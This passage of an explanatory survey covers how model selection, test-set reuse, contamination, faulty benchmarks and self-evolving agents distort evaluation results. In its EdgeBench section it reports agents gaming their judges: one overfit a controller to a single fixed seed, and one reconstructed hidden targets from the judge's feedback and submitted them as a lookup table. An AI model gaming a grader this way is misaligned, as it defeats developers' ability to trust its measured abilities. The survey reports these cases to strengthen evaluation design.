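They tested wider claims separately, by applying a predictor from one combination to the frozen runs of another. One measure was how often the predictor ranked a random run from the better half above a random run from the worse half, where guessing would score 0.5. For simple networks on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, a predictor developed on the same kind of network scored 0.998, while one developed on ResNet-18, a much deeper kind, scored 0.716. Most other transfers between types of network worked much better, so the researchers could not have known from the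 freeze alone which transfers would fail.

### When the held-in check picks the wrong version

Selecting a version by a held-in check can miss the one that does best outside the training family. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, measured this for image classifiers that learn from several kinds of image, called domains, and are then tested on a new one. For example, a classifier might learn from photographs and sketches, then have to recognise the same objects in cartoons.

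They compared nine training methods on seven datasets. For each method and test domain, they trained versions with 20 random combinations of settings, then chose between them in three ways. The first was to use reserved images from the training domains, which is a held-in check. The second was to leave out one training domain at a time, see which settings did best on the missing domain, and retrain with those settings on all the training domains. The third was to use images from the test domain, which they call an oracle because real developers would not have them.

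| How they chose the settings | Ordinary training, average over seven datasets | Invariant risk minimisation on Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved images from the training domains | 67.0% | 51.8% |
| Leaving out one training domain at a time | 63.8% | 36.3% |
| Images from the test domain | 68.9% | 70.2% |

With ordinary training, versions chosen by the held-in check scored about two points lower on average than those chosen by the oracle. Colored MNIST is an artificial dataset of handwritten digits in which the relation between a digit's colour and its label changes from one domain to another. Invariant risk minimisation is a method for finding features that work equally well in every training domain. When the held-in check chose the versions, this method looked no better on Colored MNIST than ordinary training, which scored 52.0%. The same search had produced versions that averaged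 70.2%, but the held-in check did not select them.

The settings behind the 70.2% were chosen using images from the test domain, so the figure is not a fair estimate of performance on a new domain. *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2023) warns that methods with more settings and training tricks benefit more from this practice, because their developers have more freedom to tune them to the test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that researchers clearly label results obtained this way and limit access to the test domain. They also argue that a method for generalising to new domains is incomplete until its designers specify how to choose its settings without using the test domain.

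Leaving out a training domain generally did worse than the held-in check, which is surprising because it imitates the real problem more closely. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that this method assumes the training and test domains come from one larger population of domains. When there are only a few training domains, or the test domain is unlike all of them, success on the left-out domain may be a poor guide to success on the test domain.

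The held-in check can fail for the same reason that testing on more CoinRun levels could not show whether an agent was pursuing the coin. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) found that checkpoints with high accuracy on validation images from the training domains often did badly on the test domain, and attributed this to accidental correlations that the validation images share with the training images. Selecting a version by its held-in score can therefore favour one that relies on such a correlation over one that has learned something more general.

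Developers who know which correlation to worry about can change what the check measures. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) cites evidence that choosing a model by its accuracy on the worst-performing group of cases can work much better than choosing by average accuracy. But this requires identifying the right groups and labelling the cases by group. The paper itself uses a held-in check to avoid leaking information from the test domain, but acknowledges that this may not be the best way to choose a model and that finding a better one is still an open research problem.

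Selecting a checkpoint sometimes gains nothing over a fixed rule, such as always taking the last one. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied language models that learn from worked examples. The best and worst checkpoints in a single run typically differed by 3.5 percentage points on the test, so a good choice could have helped. But over 75 runs, the checkpoints with the lowest validation loss scored 0.76 points lower on average than the last checkpoints (95% interval from 0.22 to 1.32 points lower).

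Across 60 of the runs, all on mathematics, choosing a checkpoint by the accuracy of the model's answers beat choosing by loss by 0.71 points. Compared with keeping the last checkpoint, it gained 0.01 points, with an interval from −0.33 to +0.35. Using more validation questions improved the choices slightly. Another 12 runs on common-sense questions, with choices frozen before the final test, gave similar results. Chang and colleagues treat the comparison with the last checkpoint as unresolved, so the advantage over choosing by loss does not show that choosing by accuracy is better than making no selection.

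Checkpoint selection may have mattered more for the security agent, because its holdout score fell late in training. But Normann and colleagues report benchmark scores only for the checkpoints they selected, so their results don't show whether another checkpoint would have done better on the Docker scenario.

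## ImageNet, coding benchmarks and the repeated use of one test

Suppose a team never trains on its battery but scores every version of its system on it and keeps the best. The battery has 200 items. The team has 20 versions, and each would answer exactly 50% of an endless supply of such items correctly. On 200 items, the standard error of one version's score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{200}}\approx 0.035,$$

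or 3.5 percentage points. If the versions make their errors independently, the highest of the 20 scores will on average be about 1.87 standard errors above the true value. The team will therefore keep a version that seems to score about 56.6%, which is 6.6 points too high. Anyone who doesn't know about the other 19 versions will probably be impressed, because a single version with a true score of 50% does this well only about 3% of the time.

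The same calculation gives the average excess, in percentage points, for other numbers of versions and items:

| Equally good versions compared | 200 items | 2,000 items | 50,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.4 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 6.6 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 8.9 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 11.5 | 3.6 | 0.7 |

Versions usually do differ in quality, and when they do, selection also brings a real benefit. If the true scores had a standard deviation of 3.5 points too, the best of 20 would score about 9.3 points above the average version, and about half of that lead would be real. The team couldn't tell from the battery score alone how much of the chosen version's lead was real, but scoring that version once on 200 new items would give an unbiased estimate of its true score.

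### When earlier scores shape later versions

The table is for a team that fixed its versions in advance. In practice, developers build each new version from whatever scored well, which can inflate the result much faster.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an extreme case from machine-learning competitions. Hosts such as Kaggle keep the correct test answers secret and show participants' scores on a public leaderboard. A participant who knows nothing about the task can submit many lists of random yes-or-no answers, keep the lists that score above 50%, and answer each question by a majority vote of those lists. Each kept list matches the secret answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With 1,000 random lists and 4,000 secret answers, a normal approximation puts the final score at about 61%, compared with about 52.6% for the best single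 list. The true accuracy of every list, including the final one, is 50%.

With $k$ submissions and $n$ test items, the error from choosing among fixed versions grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$, while the error from combining earlier submissions in this way grows in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$.

Nobody has to be cheating for this to happen. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst following a common procedure. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases. Each case had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so nothing could predict the label. The analyst kept an attribute if its correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard deviation from zero in each. By chance alone, about

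$$10{,}000 \times 2 \times 0.159^2 \approx 500$$

attributes pass this filter. The analyst then combined the attributes into a simple classifier. With 500 attributes, its accuracy was over 63% on both the training set and the holdout, although its true accuracy was 50%. The holdout had helped to choose the attributes, so their correlations there averaged about 1.5 standard deviations instead of zero, and 500 such small advantages are enough to produce 63%.

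### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues proposed a program called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the holdout. The analyst can examine the training set freely but can consult the holdout only through the program, which works as follows:

1. The analyst asks for an average, such as the accuracy of a classifier.
2. The program computes this average on the training set and on the holdout, and compares the gap between them with a threshold that includes some random noise.
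3. If the gap is below the threshold, the program returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the two averages are close.
4. If the gap is above the threshold, the program returns the holdout average with some noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget is used up, it answers no more questions.

The guarantee comes from *differential privacy*. A procedure has this property if replacing any single item in the data would barely change the probability of any output. An analyst who learns so little about each holdout item can't fit a classifier to their peculiarities. In theory, the number of questions the analyst can ask grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number that expose overfitting grows more slowly than the square of that size.

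In the simulation with random labels, Thresholdout used a threshold of 0.04 and prevented the false 63%. Its answers could still be off by up to about 0.04, because it returns the training average whenever the gap is smaller than that. In a second simulation, where 20 of the attributes carried some information about the label, the analyst still found a good classifier. The simulations suggest that the method works in practice, but Dwork and colleagues used a lower threshold and less noise than their proof requires, so the formal guarantee doesn't cover those settings.

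Thresholdout needs some changes before it can protect a battery drawn from outside the training family. It treats a gap between results on the training set and the holdout as a sign of overfitting. If the battery is deliberately different from the training tasks, that gap may be large from the start, and Thresholdout would quickly use up its budget. The proof allows the estimate compared with the holdout result to come from somewhere other than the training set, so a team could split the battery at random, open one half to its developers and use Thresholdout to guard the other half.

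### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is simpler because it solves a narrower problem. A leaderboard only has to show the best result so far, so it doesn't need an accurate score for every submission. Their program, the Ladder, stores the best score it has released. It releases a new score only if a submission beats the stored score by a fixed margin. Otherwise it repeats the stored score.

Suppose the margin is 2 points and five submissions in a row score 50%, 51%, 49%, 54% and 55%. The Ladder displays 50%, 50%, 50%, 54% and 54%. The participant can't tell that the second submission did slightly better than the third, and so can't build on a difference that is probably noise. At this margin, the displayed score can rise at most about 50 times, however many submissions there are, which limits how much participants can learn about the secret answers.

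Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's error is at most proportional to about $(\log(k)/n)^{1/3}$, even if participants use every earlier response to design their next submission, and that no method can do better than $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$ in the worst case. Because a good margin is hard to choose in advance, they also give a version that sets its own margin. It compares each new submission with the previous best on every test item and requires an improvement of at least one standard error of the difference. When they ran a form of the majority-vote attack against this version, the bias was no larger than chance would produce among that many random lists.

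They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on predicting the quality of photographs. The Ladder's rankings were very close to Kaggle's, with only a few neighbouring places swapped among the top ten. Little overfitting had occurred in this competition, so the replay shows that the Ladder does little harm where it isn't needed. The evidence that it prevents overfitting comes from the proof and the simulated attack.

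A participant with several accounts can get several sets of responses from a leaderboard. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy then grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The same problem could arise in a company if several teams use one battery, each with its own record of the best score, and share what they learn.

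### New images for old benchmarks

By 2019, researchers had been comparing image classifiers on the same two tests, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for almost a decade. CIFAR-10 contains small images in ten classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in a thousand. Many researchers had tuned their settings directly on the test images, which was a good reason to expect inflated scores.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. They took images from the same sources, restricted the ImageNet candidates to photographs uploaded at around the same time as the originals, and gave the labellers similar instructions. Every classifier they tested did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and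 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet classifier's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

Such a drop can have several causes. Let $L_S$ and $L_{S'}$ be a classifier's error rates on the old and new test sets, and let $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ be its average error rates on the populations that the two sets came from. Then

$$L_S-L_{S'}=(L_S-L_D)+(L_D-L_{D'})+(L_{D'}-L_{S'}).$$

The first difference on the right includes the effect of reuse, which makes $L_S$ too low if developers have fitted their choices to the old test. The middle difference is the effect of a change in the population, such as harder images. The last is sampling error in the new test, which is at most about 1 point for 10,000 images at 95% confidence.

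The drop for a single classifier can't separate reuse from a harder population, so Recht and colleagues compared many classifiers. Later ones were the product of more tuning on the old test. If their lead came from fitting that test, it should shrink on new images. It grew instead. On ImageNet, the scores followed the line

$$\text{new accuracy}\approx 1.11\times\text{old accuracy}-20.2\%,$$

so each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. On CIFAR-10, it corresponded to about 1.7 points. The ranking of the classifiers hardly changed.

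There was also direct evidence that the choice of images mattered. For ImageNet, several people had judged whether each candidate image belonged to its class. Recht and colleagues built three test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled images, and the sets differed in how often people had judged that an image belonged to its class.

| How they chose the images | Average share of people who selected an image | Average change in accuracy from the old test |
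|---|---|---|
| To match the old test's selection rates | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At random among images that at least 70% selected | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The most often selected in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

Changing this one choice moved the average by about 14 points, more than enough to account for the drop. Recht and colleagues therefore think the new population was harder, though they had tried to match the old one. They acknowledge that reuse could still have lowered every classifier's new score by about the same amount, because a uniform drop would not affect the slope or the ranking. To rule that out, they would need new images from exactly the same population as the old ones.

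Kaggle competitions come closer to that ideal because Kaggle divides the test items in two. Participants see scores on one part throughout the competition, and the other part determines the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the public and final results of more than a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Participants had a strong incentive to climb the public leaderboard, but knowing that a separate set would decide the prize may have discouraged them from fitting the public set.

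### Why reuse did less harm than the arithmetic suggests

One explanation is that image classifiers tend to fail on the same images. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in pairs and found that, on average, both were right or both were wrong on 85% of images. If their errors had been independent, the average would have been 62%.

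Luck creates smaller differences between the scores of similar versions. For two classifiers of average accuracy, 85% agreement corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.6 between their errors. If the 20 versions in the opening example had errors correlated at 0.6, the best would appear about 4.2 points too good instead of 6.6. A battery that happens to be easy would still raise all 20 scores together.

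The size of the test also matters. With the 50,000 images that most ImageNet researchers use for testing, a standard calculation guarantees that someone could score 257,397 classifiers and have a 95% chance that every score is within 1 percentage point of its classifier's true accuracy. Mania and colleagues show that accounting for similarity between classifiers raises this number about fourfold. Both guarantees assume that nobody used earlier scores to design later classifiers, but the researchers also prove that similarity can help when people do use them.

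Developers' habits may help too. Blum and Hardt point out that someone who uses a test only to check whether a new version clearly beats the previous best is in effect running the Ladder by hand.

The reassuring evidence therefore comes from large tests of similar systems. It supports reusing a battery of a few dozen or a few hundred items much less strongly, especially when the versions differ widely or an automated search has access to every score.

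### When the model may have seen the test

ImageNet researchers could keep the training and test images apart, but developers train large language models on text from much of the internet, which may include the test questions and answers. This contamination can inflate a score even if the developer runs the test only once.

In 2024, researchers checked GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics problems, against GSM1k, a set of newly written problems of the same kind. Talwar (2026) notes in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* that models' scores on the two sets are correlated, but that this may not be enough to estimate how well a model does on new problems. An old test can thus rank models fairly well while giving each the wrong absolute score. As with ImageNet, a lower score on the new problems could also mean that they are harder, so the gap alone doesn't measure contamination.

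Talwar asks what a test can show when the model may have trained on every item. In the worst case, the model has memorised the answers and fails on everything else, and the evaluator cannot tell because every answer on the test is correct. This is a serious problem if the model could be given many cases outside the test, but not if the test covers nearly everything that users will ask.

Let $a_t$ be the probability that a randomly drawn case falls outside the $t$ most common cases. If $a_t$ is close to zero for a moderate $t$, a sample of manageable size will include the cases that make up most of the distribution, and the model's performance on that sample is a good estimate even if the model memorised it. Talwar proves that, apart from trivial exceptions, these are the only distributions for which an evaluator can get an accurate estimate from the model's answers to the old items alone.

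For some practical tasks, a test can cover most of the cases that come up in use. In a collection of 4.2 billion words from Reddit, the 10,000 most common words account for nearly 93% of all occurrences, so testing a speech program on those words could cover most of its use. A transit agency's chatbot must be able to give the price of a monthly pass, and leaving that question out of the test because it appeared in the training data would make the test worse. But claims that behaviour carries over to new situations are usually about less common cases, where memorised answers don't help.

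An evaluator can do better by asking the model about fresh inputs, even without knowing the right answers. Suppose the correct answers follow a linear rule $f$. Then $f(x)$ must equal $f(x+r)-f(r)$ for any $r$, so the evaluator can pick a random $r$ and check whether the model's three answers satisfy this equation. A model that has only memorised its answer for $x$ will probably fail. Talwar compares this to shuffling the options in multiple-choice questions, which significantly lowered models' scores on several benchmarks. Such checks work only where the evaluator knows how the right answers to different questions are related.

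### Faulty items in coding benchmarks

A test item can also be wrong. In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix problems in real software, and a program then tests the repaired code. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems from the benchmark that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training, and OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

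Contamination usually raises the score, because a model can recall a solution instead of working it out, while tests that reject correct code usually lower it. The 138 problems were 27.6% of the benchmark, so the faulty ones the audit found make up at least 16% of the whole. A model that always wrote correct code, but never in the form the faulty tests require, would score no more than about 84%. The two faults can also combine, because a model that remembers the original solution can pass a test that would reject a different correct one. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect better memory more than better programming.

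Faulty tests and contamination also need different remedies. A developer can repair a faulty test and rescore the old answers, but this doesn't help if the model has memorised the solution. Writing new problems deals with the contamination, but their tests may also be faulty.

In July 2026, OpenAI also withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro, the coding benchmark on which Mehta and colleagues had measured a 5.8-point gain from training on office tasks. Faulty items don't necessarily undermine this kind of comparison, since the faults are the same before and after training, but they make it harder to interpret either score as the share of problems solved.

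A new coding agent can also score higher mainly because it retries failed tasks. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, several elaborate agents run their code on example tests and try again if it fails. *AI Agents That Matter* compared them with a baseline that just asked the model again, up to five times, while gradually making its output more random. The baseline's accuracy was not significantly different from that of the best agent, and one of the elaborate agents cost over 50 times as much to run. Retrying can produce better code, because code that passes the example tests is more likely to be correct. But without this baseline, researchers could easily credit the gain to planning or debugging.

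### Agents that fit their own judge

An agent can now make in one day the repeated submissions that used to take a research community years. *EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) describes a benchmark of 134 tasks on which agents work for at least 12 hours. They can submit their work to a judge, a separate program with hidden test cases, and use its feedback to improve. While building the benchmark, the researchers looked for cases where the score rose but the ability it was supposed to measure did not.

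In one task, the agent had to make a simulated two-legged robot walk over rough ground. At first, the judge scored each submission on a single episode with the same random seed, so the terrain never changed. One agent's controller earned a return of 301.5 on that seed but averaged about 12 over 100 other episodes. The agent had fitted its controller to that seed through the scores, even though the judge's test items stayed hidden.

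Another agent played NetHack, a dungeon game that involves a lot of chance. It removed a fixed random seed from its own program, which made its results more variable, and submitted 311 times. Its best score was 1,501 and its average was 484. The best score alone would reflect luck and the number of attempts as well as skill, as in the example of the 20 versions.

Detailed feedback can reveal the answers. In a task to predict fluid flow, the judge returned the absolute error for each case. If a guess of 0 has an error of 3, the answer must be 3 or −3, and one more guess shows which. An agent reconstructed the hidden targets over more than 400 submissions and submitted them as a lookup table. The table got a perfect score of 1.000, while the best submission that modelled the physics scored 0.165.

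The researchers revised or dropped the affected tasks, so none of these scores counts as a result of the final benchmark. They now use several hidden seeds to evaluate tasks that involve chance, give less detailed feedback where it could expose answers, and limit how often an agent can submit. The last two measures limit how much an agent can learn from the test, as Thresholdout and the Ladder do, but without their mathematical guarantees. *EdgeBench* acknowledges that the controls won't stop every attack of this kind.

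### Hidden and renewed tests

Many benchmark designers respond to these problems by keeping some items secret, as the ARC Prize Foundation did with most of its ARC-AGI-3 games. Developers can then find bugs and compare ideas on the public games without using up the private ones.

Keeping a test hidden prevents developers from training directly on its items, but each score they receive still reveals something about the hidden items. Talwar notes that a hidden test can leak through repeated measurement as well as through a break-in, and that perhaps only large institutions can keep one secure. The organisation running the test therefore has to limit how often developers can submit and how much detail it gives in the results.

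Comparing public and private scores doesn't always measure overfitting. ARC-AGI-3's private games are deliberately unlike its public ones, so a lower private score may reflect overfitting to the public games, the greater novelty of the private ones, or both. To measure the effect of reuse alone, both sets would have to come from the same population, as in a Kaggle competition.

Replacing the items regularly limits how long anyone can fit a system to them. But if scores then fall, the old items may have leaked or the new ones may be harder, a problem Recht and colleagues faced with their new images. Running older systems on both sets helps, because a harder test should lower their scores too. A better solution is to collect a large pool of items at the start, divide it at random and keep some parts sealed for later years. Recht and colleagues knew of no such reserve for ImageNet or CIFAR-10.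 With one, they could have attributed any drop larger than sampling error to how developers had used the old test.

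## Agents that rewrite their own skills and tools

An agent built on a language model can learn without any change to the model's weights by editing stored text or code that it will use on later tasks. It can edit a memory of lessons from past attempts, a *skill* (written instructions or code for one kind of job), or the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. Researchers call such agents self-evolving. Agents base these edits on results from practice tasks, so the edits can overfit to those tasks just as weights can.

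### Repaired failures and new tasks

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, studied agents that start with nothing stored and learn only from failure. Let $S_t$ be the stored material after task $t$, and $\tau_t$ the record of the agent's attempt. Then

$$S_t = \begin{cases} S_{t-1} & \text{if the attempt succeeded,}\\ U(S_{t-1},\tau_t) & \text{if it failed,}\end{cases}$$

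where $U$ is the procedure by which the same model reviews the record and edits the stored material. A separate program checks each attempt, but neither the agent nor the reviewing model sees the verdict, so the review has to work out from the record alone what went wrong.

The researchers tried three existing methods. ReasoningBank stores lessons in a memory, SkillOpt edits a single skill document, and Evo-Harness adds guidance to the harness. They ran the methods with ten language models on four benchmarks, though not in every combination.

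| Benchmark | What the agent does | Practice tasks | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Finds and handles household objects through text commands | up to 200 | 134 |
| τ²-Bench-Verified | Handles customer requests for airlines, shops and phone companies | up to 50 | 100 |
| WebArena-Verified | Finds information and makes changes on four websites | up to 30 per site | 27 to 47 per site |
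| WebShop | Finds and buys a product that meets a description | up to 80 | 80 |

Each model practised on different tasks, because Zhao and colleagues used only tasks that the model had failed three times without stored experience. After each edit, they froze the stored material and gave the agent one more attempt at the failed tasks that had prompted the edit. At successive checkpoints, they also ran the frozen agent once on every held-out task, and these results never influenced later edits.

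When agents retried tasks they had failed on the WebArena websites, between 3.5% and 15.4% of the retries succeeded, depending on the model and site. But most agents finished at or below their starting score on held-out WebArena tasks, and most WebShop scores changed little or fell. The results below are percentages of tasks solved for WebArena and average scores out of 100 for WebShop.

| Model and method | Held-out tasks | Before practice | After practice |
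|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, ReasoningBank | WebArena, Reddit | 25.9 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, ReasoningBank | WebArena, Reddit | 55.6 | 48.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ReasoningBank | WebArena, shop administration | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Evo-Harness | WebShop | 31.1 | 23.8 |
| GLM-5.1, SkillOpt | WebShop | 27.4 | 27.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, SkillOpt | WebShop | 21.6 | 32.2 |

The curves for ALFWorld and τ²-Bench also show small gains and some declines. On ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-27B with SkillOpt repaired more failures than Qwen3.5-4B, but its held-out score still fell. Extending practice to 800 ALFWorld tasks did not produce lasting gains.

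Some of the repairs may be due to luck. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time will fail it four times in a row 41% of the time, so a few such tasks will get through the filter. A fifth attempt will sometimes succeed even if the agent has learned nothing. The WebArena results include no retries without the new experience, so they can't show how often this happened.

Zhao and colleagues filtered the practice tasks for difficulty but not the held-out tasks, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B could already solve 15 of the 27 held-out Reddit tasks before it practised. Its held-out score could therefore fall because advice drawn from hard tasks made it fail tasks it could already solve. That would matter to users, but it is a different problem from failing to solve new hard tasks. Reporting separate scores for held-out tasks that the model had also failed three times would distinguish the two problems.

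### Wrong lessons and narrow lessons

Many of the lessons were wrong. In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to look at a statue under a desk lamp. It spent 20 of its 30 steps searching ten drawers, found the statue on a shelf, left it there and ran out of steps while looking for the lamp. In the lesson it stored, the agent described this search as a success and recommended checking every container of one kind before trying another. Annotators reviewed the ALFWorld lessons that Qwen3.5-27B wrote with ReasoningBank. They found that the model credited something that had contributed to the failure in 41.3% of the updates and misidentified the cause of the failure in 46.5%. An update could contain both errors.

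In five combinations of model, method and benchmark, Zhao and colleagues kept only the lessons or harness changes that people had checked and found correct. This modestly improved performance on the practice tasks in all five, but in four of them the final held-out score was no better than with no stored experience. The correct lessons were often too closely tied to the steps and conditions of the original task.

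Held-out scores improved more when agents learned from successful attempts than when they learned from failures, even when the failures came with feedback from the checking program. This suggests that an example of a complete, working procedure is more useful than an explanation of a mistake. But the successful attempts came from practice tasks the model had already solved three times, so those tasks were also easier.

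*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) reports a similar misdiagnosis. Each model began with a 49-line harness and rewrote it after every batch of 60 tasks from five benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Luna made its harness delete old messages when a conversation grew long. This removed information it needed, so its attempts took longer. Luna concluded that it was repeating useless actions, and over the next three rounds it cut the history kept after each deletion from 480,000 characters to 48,000. Its average held-out score ended 9.2 points below the original harness's (95% interval 4.8 to 13.8). Xu's system accepted any new version that ran, so it could not catch the mistake.

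### Skills frozen before the test

Piao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, compared five self-evolving methods and a skill the model wrote once and never revised. All used the same language model and the same task split. The test tasks were withheld until each method had chosen its final skill. Unlike the agents in the failure-only experiment, these methods could use successful attempts and feedback if designed to.

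Piao and colleagues measured each skill's gain over an agent with no skill, then defined

$$\text{retention} = \text{gain on test tasks} - \text{gain on training tasks}.$$

On SpreadsheetBench, where the agent edits spreadsheets, EvoSkill raised the training score from 42.5% to 60.0% and the test score from 27.5% to 30.0%. The gains were 17.5 and 2.5 points, so retention, the test gain minus the training gain, was −15 points. Comparing only the final scores, 60.0% and 30.0%, would overstate the shortfall, because the agent with no skill also scored 15 points lower on the test tasks.

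Six methods on six benchmarks produced 36 results. The skill improved the training score in 21 of them. Of these, 5 kept the whole gain on the test, 13 kept part of it and 3 kept none. This is more encouraging than the result of the failure-only experiment. But in 10 of the 36 results, the agent scored lower on the test with the skill than without it.

The individual figures are imprecise because each test had only 17 to 40 tasks. The best retention in the study, +3.4 points, came from solving one more of 40 training tasks and one more of 17 test tasks. Including only skills whose training scores rose also favours those that were lucky in training, which tends to lower the average retention.

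The skills suggest one way the gains were lost. In one run on a benchmark of biomedical programming tasks, the SkillOpt method rewrote an instruction so that it told the agent to create a summary file every time, instead of only when the task required one. The training score rose by 5 points, but the test score fell by 5. An earlier edit in the same run, which added general checks of the output, had raised the training score by only 2.5 points but the test score by 10. A language model, judging from the text alone, predicted that both edits would do harm. Its predictions for 45 such edits were only weakly related to the test results on SpreadsheetBench and unrelated to them on the biomedical tasks. Piao and colleagues conclude that developers have to run an edit to find out whether it helps.

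Their own method keeps only a guide to writing skills, from which the model writes a new skill for each task. It had the highest test score on every benchmark, by 4.3 to 22.5 points. But unlike the other methods, it could also check its output and retry once. As with the elaborate coding agents on HumanEval, a simple baseline with the same number of attempts would show how much of the lead came from retrying.

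### Three more tasks out of 41

In *DarwinX*, the evolved harness solved 28 of 41 held-out command-line tasks. The original harness solved 25 with the same language model, Opus 4.8, so the gain was three tasks, or 7.3 percentage points.

Both versions attempted the same tasks, so an exact paired test can compare them task by task. Tasks that both versions solved, or both failed, give no information about which is better. If the versions were equally good, each remaining task would be like a coin toss, equally likely to favour either one. In the best case for the new harness, it solved three extra tasks and lost none. The probability that three tosses all favour the same version is

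$$p = 2\times\left(\tfrac12\right)^3 = 0.25.$$

A difference at least this one-sided would therefore arise by chance a quarter of the time. *DarwinX* reports $p = 0.45$, which is what the test gives if the new harness gained five tasks and lost two:

$$p = 2\times\frac{\binom70+\binom71+\binom72}{2^7} = \frac{58}{128}\approx 0.45.$$

A new version that loses no tasks must still gain at least six to bring $p$ below 0.05 in this test. Six tasks are about 15 percentage points on a set of 41 but 1.2 points on a set of 500. A small held-out set can show a very large improvement or a collapse, but not the gain of a few points that most edits bring. The fall from 7 to 2 of 27 Reddit tasks in the failure-only experiment does not pass this test, because $p$ is 0.06 even if the agent lost five tasks and gained none.

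The evolved harness may still be better even though the result is not statistically significant, and *DarwinX* calls the comparison suggestive. In a second comparison, with GPT-5.5 as the language model, the score also rose by three tasks, from 20 to 23. However, the score of 20 counts three runs that broke down for technical reasons as failures, which could account for the whole difference. A reference harness from before the practice on this benchmark also solved 28 of the 41 tasks with Opus 4.8, so the evolved harness's score doesn't show that this practice was necessary, even if the evolved harness is better than the original.

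*DarwinX* also reports that four specialised harnesses from the search solved 24, 25, 26 and 27 of the tasks. The merged harness solved 28, which the paper treats as evidence for keeping a diverse population of versions, but a lead of one task over the best specialist is too small to support this.

### Held out from what?

The term "held-out" is incomplete until the developers specify what they withheld, which may be individual tasks, a type of task, an interface or a whole benchmark. A system can succeed on one of these and fail on another.

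*HarnessBandit* (Wei, Tu and colleagues, 2026) provides an example, although the study changed a model's weights instead of letting an agent edit its own harness. The researchers trained a small language model by reinforcement learning on 2,000 tasks, which it attempted through several harnesses, and then tested it on two suites of new tasks. The 147 PinchBench tasks ran through OpenClaw, one of the training harnesses, and the 161 ClawEval tasks ran through a harness the model had never used.

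| Training | PinchBench: new tasks, familiar harness | ClawEval: new tasks, new harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.330 | 0.534 |
| Two harnesses, mixed | 0.493 | 0.490 |
| Six harnesses, mixed | 0.331 | 0.510 |
| Six harnesses, scheduled by HarnessBandit | 0.506 | 0.556 |

Both columns are results on held-out tasks. A developer who trained with two harnesses and ran only PinchBench would report a large gain on new tasks, while one who ran only ClawEval would report a loss. The HarnessBandit scheduler uses one harness at a time. It favours harnesses where the model's attempts currently earn varied rewards and whose weight updates point in a similar direction to the other harnesses' updates. This gave the best average score on both suites, but on ClawEval the trained model solved 43 tasks in all three attempts, the same number as the untrained model.

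Training with two harnesses may have taught the model habits that suit only those harnesses, but the suites also differ in their tasks and scoring. To isolate the effect of the interface, Wei and colleagues would have to run the same tasks through both a familiar and an unfamiliar harness. As in the simulated worlds of XLand and Kinetix, a claim that some factor doesn't matter requires a test that withholds that factor.

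The four levels of claim in *AI Agents That Matter* need different holdouts. For self-evolving agents, these could be:

| Level of claim | Suitable holdout |
|---|---|
| One fixed distribution | New spreadsheets that need familiar kinds of edit |
| One task under changing conditions | Bugs in code repositories absent from practice |
| A whole domain | For a browser agent, tasks in an application absent from practice |
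| Any domain | For a bug-fixing agent, customer complaints |

Piao and colleagues' benchmarks cover the first two levels. Their spreadsheet tasks were new but shared types of operation with the training tasks. Their bug-fixing tasks came from new repositories, and their health questions came from new medical specialties. The researchers describe all of this as generalisation within one type of task. Six benchmarks were too few to tell whether skills carry over less well when the test tasks are further from training. Every method helped on the new medical specialties, but only the researchers' own method helped on the bioinformatics tasks, even though those could involve the same software packages as training.

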